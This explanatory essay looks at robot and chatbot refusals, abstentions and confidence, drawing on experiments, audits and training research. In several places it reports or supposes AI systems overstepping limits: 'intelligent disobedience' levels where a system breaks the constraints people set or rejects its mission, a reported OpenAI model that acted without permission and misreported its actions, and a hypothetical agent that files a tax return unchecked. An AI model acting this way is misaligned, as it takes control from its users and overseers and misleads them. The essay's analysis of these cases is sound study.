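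Briggs and Scheutz planned to ask people how appropriate and helpful they found such replies, but in 2015 they had only the demonstration. According to Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?*, a British tabloid called the work "terrifying", while one of Slate's own writers found it "adorable" but a bit "dangerous". IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* was calmer, arguing that computers that obeyed everyone would cause a destructive mess. "Terrifying" and "adorable" are words for a creature with intentions, so they suggest that people saw the robot as an agent, but they don't show whether people thought it was clever.

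### A hint and a wallet

Jackson, Wen and Williams tested whether a robot's refusal should be as forceful as the request is wrong. Their 58 American participants watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught two students to play Battleship. One student left the room to take a phone call. The other then asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

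The robot either asked whether the student was sure about making such a request or gave a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Everyone saw all four combinations, in varying orders, and rated each on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Asked for a hint | Asked to look in the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions the request | Harshness about right; no clear change in likeability | Perhaps not harsh enough; no clear change in likeability |
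| Robot rebukes the student | Much too harsh; likeability fell | Harshness about right; no clear change in likeability |

The researchers reported Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor was almost 89,000 for the claim that the rebuke over a hint was too harsh, but under 3, which is weak evidence, for the claim that the question about the wallet was too soft. Likeability fell clearly only when the robot rebuked the student over the hint, with a factor of 96. A designer who is unsure how serious a request is should therefore err towards the milder reply.

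Participants also found the robot too polite when it merely questioned the request to look in the wallet, rating its politeness at 67 on a scale where 50 was ideal. They had already found it slightly too polite, at 60, before anyone asked it for anything.

These participants were onlookers who wanted neither a hint nor the money, so the results don't show how the student would have felt. The experiment can guide how a robot should refuse, but because the robot objected in every version, it can't show whether people think more highly of a robot that refuses than of one that obeys. It also measured likeability, not perceived intelligence.

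Proportion might still be relevant to intelligence. A robot that is as stern about a game as about a theft seems unable to tell them apart. Goody-2 was a joke about this. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) write in *What a Thing to Say!* that people expect robots to respond to bad requests competently and in proportion. Their participants wanted robots to adjust their politeness, but not to copy human manners exactly.

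Jackson and Williams argue in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* that ordinary people naturally see robots with language as social and moral agents. People who see a robot this way can credit it for refusing to open the wallet, but they can also blame it for being rude.

### The guide dog at the kerb

A guide dog's handler tells it to go forward, but the dog notices a car approaching and stays where it is. Trainers teach dogs to do this and call it intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI systems working alongside people should have the same ability.

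The argument builds on a five-step model by Mirsky and Stone, which is easiest to follow with the dog:

1. It has a standing goal, to keep the handler safe.
2. It recognises the handler's immediate goal, to cross the road.
3. It works out how the handler means to do this, by walking straight ahead now.
4. It checks that plan against both goals and finds a conflict with the first.
5. It resolves the conflict, which for an AI system could mean suggesting another plan, asking a question or overriding the command.

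Briggs and Scheutz's robot judged one command at a time, but Mirsky wants a system to judge the plan behind the command as well. For example, a handler might ask a guide robot to take a turning that is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot should propose another route while there is still time to take it. This is harder than refusing, because the robot has to understand what the person is trying to achieve.

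Mirsky cites an argument by Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz that an agent must understand an instruction to disobey it. This is the best theoretical reason to think that saying no could make a machine look intelligent. But an onlooker can't always tell disobedience from a fault. Mirsky notes that a machine with no autonomy may seem rebellious because it has misinterpreted an order.

The dog's refusal looks intelligent to a bystander who sees the car. If the dog sat down at a crossing that looked empty, the bystander would probably think it stubborn or badly trained, even if the dog had heard an electric car coming round the corner. As with experts who say a question has no answer, whether the dog gets credit depends on whether other people can see the reason. The handler can't see the car and has to rely on past experience with the dog.

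Mirsky also suggests that people can see a machine that disobeys for good reason as having more status and power than one that always complies, partly because such disobedience displays expertise. The suggestion comes from applying an existing framework for describing power, not from an experiment. Power is also different from intelligence, and people may respect a machine's judgement while resenting its power over them.

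The account becomes more troubling as systems gain autonomy. Mirsky grades disobedience by how much freedom a system already has. A dog that won't step into the road is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control. At level 4, a system disobeys by breaking the constraints people have placed on it. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, the system would reject its mission altogether.

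The dog prevents harm by doing less than its handler ordered, and if it is wrong about the car, the two of them lose a few seconds. The warehouse robot does more than anyone authorised, and will have needlessly taken explosives out of a secure area if it is wrong about the fire.

### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations, which lets them enforce a boundary as well as state one. Anthropic based the decision partly on tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed what the company called "apparent distress" with real users who wanted harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it had the option. It mostly behaved this way when users persisted after several refusals.

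Anthropic presents Claude's ability to end conversations as a precaution with little downside, in case its models' welfare matters, and says it is also somewhat relevant to safeguards. It directs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Users can edit an earlier message and continue from there within seconds, so the boundary closes only one line of conversation.

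Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* suggested that the feature could help end jailbreaking, in which people try to talk a model out of its rules. That would also make it a security measure. The reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting.

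That might have been a failure, or Claude might have judged correctly that a journalist's test was not one of the extreme cases Anthropic had in mind. The reporter couldn't tell which from the outside. Most people get no chance to judge a boundary that a system rarely enforces, and Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature.

### Seeming to think and seeming to feel

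When Claude ends a conversation, the user could conclude that Claude made a decision, or that it was upset. These impressions may affect trust differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming investigated this in July and August 2024 with 410 Americans, who rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, half related to intelligence and half to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness.

Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and were allowed to change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

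On a scale from 1 to 100, people rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 on average and its capacity for experience at 12. People who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it did so slightly less often. The link with intelligence was much stronger.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. But the researchers found strong evidence that these people were no more likely to follow its advice.

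The study found only associations, so it can't show that making a system seem more intelligent would make people follow its advice. Ratings of intelligence were also unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so participants who trusted an adviser that seemed intelligent weren't necessarily getting good advice. The task was purely factual, and people might prefer a system that seems to feel for advice on grief or a failing marriage.

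ChatGPT also didn't refuse anything in this experiment. But if the associations reflect cause and effect, a chatbot's reason for setting a boundary matters. Closing a conversation because it recognises an attempt at fraud might make it seem more intelligent, while closing one because the conversation is distressing might make it seem more capable of feeling, which wouldn't help it persuade anyone about a tax rule.

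The way a chatbot is presented sometimes influences how much mind people see in it. In a study of 529 people, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found that news stories describing these models in human terms made no difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that calling them companions did.

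### Setting a boundary and keeping within one

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent, a system that can use software as well as talk, to draft her tax return and leave it for her to check. She suggests claiming a holiday as a business trip. The agent politely declines, explains why and completes the rest. Then it logs in to the tax authority's website and submits the return. The agent's refusal set a sensible boundary, but it broke Ruth's own boundary when it submitted the return before she had checked it.

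OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 29 September, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported, citing the previous day's Wall Street Journal, that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model could continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

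The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as finding a line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". An agent that stops when it is denied access may be respecting a limit or may have given up too soon. A user who wanted the job done could easily assume it gave up, and so mistake keeping within a boundary for a lack of ability.

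When a system oversteps a boundary, the user may not see it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Ruth can see her agent decline to invent a business trip because the refusal is on her screen, but to find out that it has filed the return, she depends on its own report or a letter from the tax authority.

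## Whether users penalise systems that answer everything

Many people expect users to eventually penalise a chatbot that never admits ignorance. To do so, users have to notice its errors, blame them on its failure to admit ignorance, and then rely on it less or switch to another chatbot. If any of these steps fails, most of the penalty disappears.

Users always notice an "I don't know", but they can easily miss an error. In the invented example of two systems given the same 100 questions, System A answered them all and got 30 wrong, while System B declined 25 and got 9 wrong. A user who notices one error in ten and counts abstentions as failures would see about 3 failures from A and about 26 from B. Each error she noticed would have to bother her about 12 times as much as an abstention before she preferred B. If she noticed every error, each would have to bother her only about 1.2 times as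 much.

### Errors that auditors notice

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, released a test of how well language models answer questions about British public services. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a model write 22,066 questions and answers from pages on the government's website, gov.uk. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four of the models behind ChatGPT.

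The models abstained on between 0% and 1.37% of the questions. Even these rates may be too high, because the program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about one in 150 ordinary answers. Only Kimi K2 abstained significantly more often than that error rate would explain. But the program counted answers with disclaimers as answers, so the models may have hedged more often than they abstained.

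Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so rarely abstaining wasn't necessarily a fault, but the models didn't always answer correctly. Their average scores for matching the official facts ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1, and scores varied widely between questions. Qwen3-32B, which never abstained, gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the return it must file. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who followed this advice could pay for an order and never learn that she hadn't needed it.

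Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report on why people follow wrong advice from machines. Some overlook signs of an error, and others think the machine's judgement is better than their own. People check more when checking is easy. McVerry reports that in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, nearly half of the participants who could check a claim did so. But most chatbots don't put a fact-checking button beside each answer.

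NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tested leading chatbots on false claims since July 2024. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard writes three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. It then records whether the chatbot refutes the claim, repeats it or gives a non-response.

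NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% to 0% between August 2024 and August 2025, while their repetitions of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that had cited the date when their training data ended, or declined to discuss sensitive topics, now answered from material they found online, including propaganda.

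Other editions make the trend less clear. IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* gives the first edition's results, NewsGuard (2025) gives those for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July. The last column below and the refutation rates for both Augusts are calculated from the published figures.

| | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Refuted the claim | False share of answers given |
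|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, false claims rose by 17 percentage points and refutations by 14, so as chatbots became more willing to answer, they also gave many more good answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) makes a similar point. From July 2024 to August 2025, false claims rose by only 5 points and refutations by 24. Between July and August 2025, false claims jumped by 15 points while non-responses fell by only 5, so something else must explain most of that jump. One possibility is the choice of claims NewsGuard tested each month.

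NewsGuard's non-responses also aren't all honest admissions of ignorance. The category covers any generic statement that fails to refute the claim, and a third of the prompts come from someone trying to spread a falsehood, so a chatbot that declines those may be following a policy. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts by saying that people use chatbots this way. NewsGuard also criticises chatbots' earlier practice of refusing to answer, saying it "left users in the dark" in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

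The problem has continued into 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28%. NewsGuard tested the same 11 services again in May, but the public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no rates. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims in circulation, even after the charity had published articles on those claims.

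NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR used no malicious prompts, so its result isn't comparable with NewsGuard's series.

In one of the failures in NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It warned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, but a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would not have seen the warning or noticed the error.

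All of these auditors already knew the right answers. Ordinary users seldom do, which is usually why they are asking.

### When an answer is always available

An AI that always answers may also make people less aware of what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model got wrong almost every time.

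In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of questions, while those with access to it declined 3%. Across all conditions with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI therefore seems to have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Access to AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

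Participants lost nothing for a wrong answer in those conditions, so it made sense to try the AI's suggestion instead of leaving a blank. Three of the experiments therefore included groups who earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, people with AI still declined only 8% of the questions. They got 16% right and about 76% wrong, which would lose a participant about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI declined 41% and got 27% right, which would lose a participant about 3 cents.

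In the same experiment, people were somewhat more careful when money was at stake, consulting the AI on an average of 4.5 questions rather than 5.3. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results. With no money at stake, people who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who had no AI.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and its experiments used one kind of question and small sums of money. They also tested an AI that was nearly always wrong, which people don't usually encounter. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly. People might decline just as rarely with a reliable AI, but this would harm them much less.

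IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, notes that the experiments didn't test whether uncertainty labels would help. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought of the AI or whether they would use it again. The results suggest why people may miss errors, but they don't show how people react to the errors they notice.

### Blame and departure

People can lose a lot of trust in a confident system when they learn it was wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues ran a betting game in which players decided how far to trust an AI system that stated its confidence. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged players' trust and their results, and trust recovered very slowly. Confident errors and hesitant right answers did different kinds of damage, so players were responding to more than whether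 the answer was right.

That is good evidence that misplaced confidence can be harmful, but players in a betting game learn how their bets turn out, while everyday chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. Warren and colleagues' newer experiment also gives less reason to think people blame a chatbot for lacking restraint. Once participants knew whether the chatbot had been right, its signals of confidence made no detectable difference to their trust, so they seem to have blamed it mainly for being wrong.

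In some cases people don't lose trust in a system that gives wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor putting them under time pressure eliminated the pattern.

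If a chatbot gives Ruth a wrong tax figure, she could blame her own badly worded question, the website the chatbot drew on, or chatbots in general. She has a reason to look for a chatbot that says it doesn't know more often only if she concludes that this one should have said so. Researchers have measured how much trust falls after an error much more often than they have asked people what they think caused the error.

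People sometimes keep relying on a system after losing trust in it. Ibrahim and colleagues review models in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they would be without it, and how serious an error would be. They also describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore or avoid a system that could help them, sometimes because of its past errors. So a user may abandon a chatbot after one glaring mistake, or keep using it because she thinks she would do even worse alone.

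*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that people rely more on AI they consider accurate, particularly on subjects they know little about. They are also least likely to catch errors on those subjects.

Usage data that could settle the question are scarce. According to a Gartner survey cited in IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust*, 25% of people who had used a government's conversational assistant were unwilling, or only slightly willing, to try one again. Their reasons might have been false answers, too many abstentions, or an assistant that didn't understand them. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. They asked fewer than three each on average, which gave them little chance to discover an error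 and change their habits.

Users may also have had no alternative that declined to answer more often. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in August 2025, and none gave a single non-response. Users could have switched to a more accurate chatbot, since The Decoder reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of cases and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. Perplexity, which had refuted every false claim a year earlier, now repeated almost half. To test whether users penalise such a decline, researchers would need to match audits like these with records of which users stayed and which left.

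### How ratings train the next system

A user's reaction to a reply can influence later versions of the system. Developers train reward models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies. The reward models' scores predict those choices with the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses to turn votes into rankings. When developers then train the system to earn higher scores, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

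This process can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. Suppose that two replies differ only in that one adds "I'm not sure", and raters choose the plain one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 between their scores. If training fully achieved its mathematical aim, then

new odds of a plain reply = old odds × e^(gap ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β at 0.1, the odds of a plain reply increase about 58 times. A system that began by hedging half of these replies would end up hedging fewer than 2% of them. With β at 1, it would still hedge 40%. Real training doesn't fully reach this optimum, and it rewards many other qualities at once, but the example shows how a system could become much more assertive than its raters ever asked it to be.

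*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive replies were and found that this skewed how many factual errors people thought the replies contained. It also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined collections of human preferences that developers use for training and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty.

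Developers increasingly use other models as judges, and these have shown a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the answer's quality. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to replies that expressed either certainty or doubt. The penalty was larger for doubt, so even a correct answer would lose marks for expressing it.

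Those judges are now old, and newer ones may be fairer, but there is some reason for caution. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check which of their participants' replies withheld judgement and which were tentative guesses, but dropped the plan because both models proved unreliable at it. A judge that confuses a tentative guess such as "green?" with "I don't know" would struggle to reward either appropriately.

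However, human raters don't always penalise doubt. In OpenAI's collective alignment project, people largely agreed with the company's rules on expressing uncertainty, perhaps because they had time to compare four replies and explain their choices.

### What developers ask of their models

At least two leading developers have published rules that favour doubt over confident error. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It advises the assistant to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Nahar and colleagues' participants differed from this ranking in one important respect, as they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with no answer.

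In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed".

A rule has little effect unless training rewards a model for following it. OpenAI can make a model more restrained when it tries, as gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions on SimpleQA. But GPT-5.2, a later model, abstained on only 0.2% of questions about public services. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public service questions were probably easier and neither figure shows how many abstentions were justified. But they suggest that a model can be restrained on one kind of question and hardly ever abstain on another.

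### Whether better scoring would be enough

If the problem lies in the scoring, developers could change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers in tests, and the same penalty could apply in training, where a developer who knows the right answer can penalise an error that a rater would have missed. In a related approach, Leng and colleagues adjusted training to raise the reward for stated confidence when the answer was good and lower it when the answer was bad. This made the models' stated confidence more accurate while largely preserving their other abilities.

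This works best when someone can establish the right answer. A developer can check a tax threshold against gov.uk, but has no such reference for advice about a failing marriage. On questions like that, training still depends on which answers people or other models prefer.

In a September 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. If he is right, a company that fixed its scoring would lose customers to rivals whose systems went on guessing.

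Xing's prediction is plausible but untested. He based the 30% on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of factual uncertainty, which deals largely with rare facts, such as birthdays, that most people seldom ask about. The professionals who gave up on AVA when it kept abstaining offer some support for his argument. But AVA abstained much less after the World Bank gave it more source material, and a company can likewise reduce abstentions by letting a chatbot search the web. NewsGuard's audits show, however, that searching introduces errors when a chatbot can't judge its sources.

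Institutions choose chatbots too. A government department can read the Open Data Institute's results before it buys one, and NewsGuard gives its results for named chatbots to the European Commission and others. Institutions like these can penalise errors that the public would never notice. But they don't have to put up with the abstentions themselves, so a department might buy the most careful chatbot and find that people stop using it.
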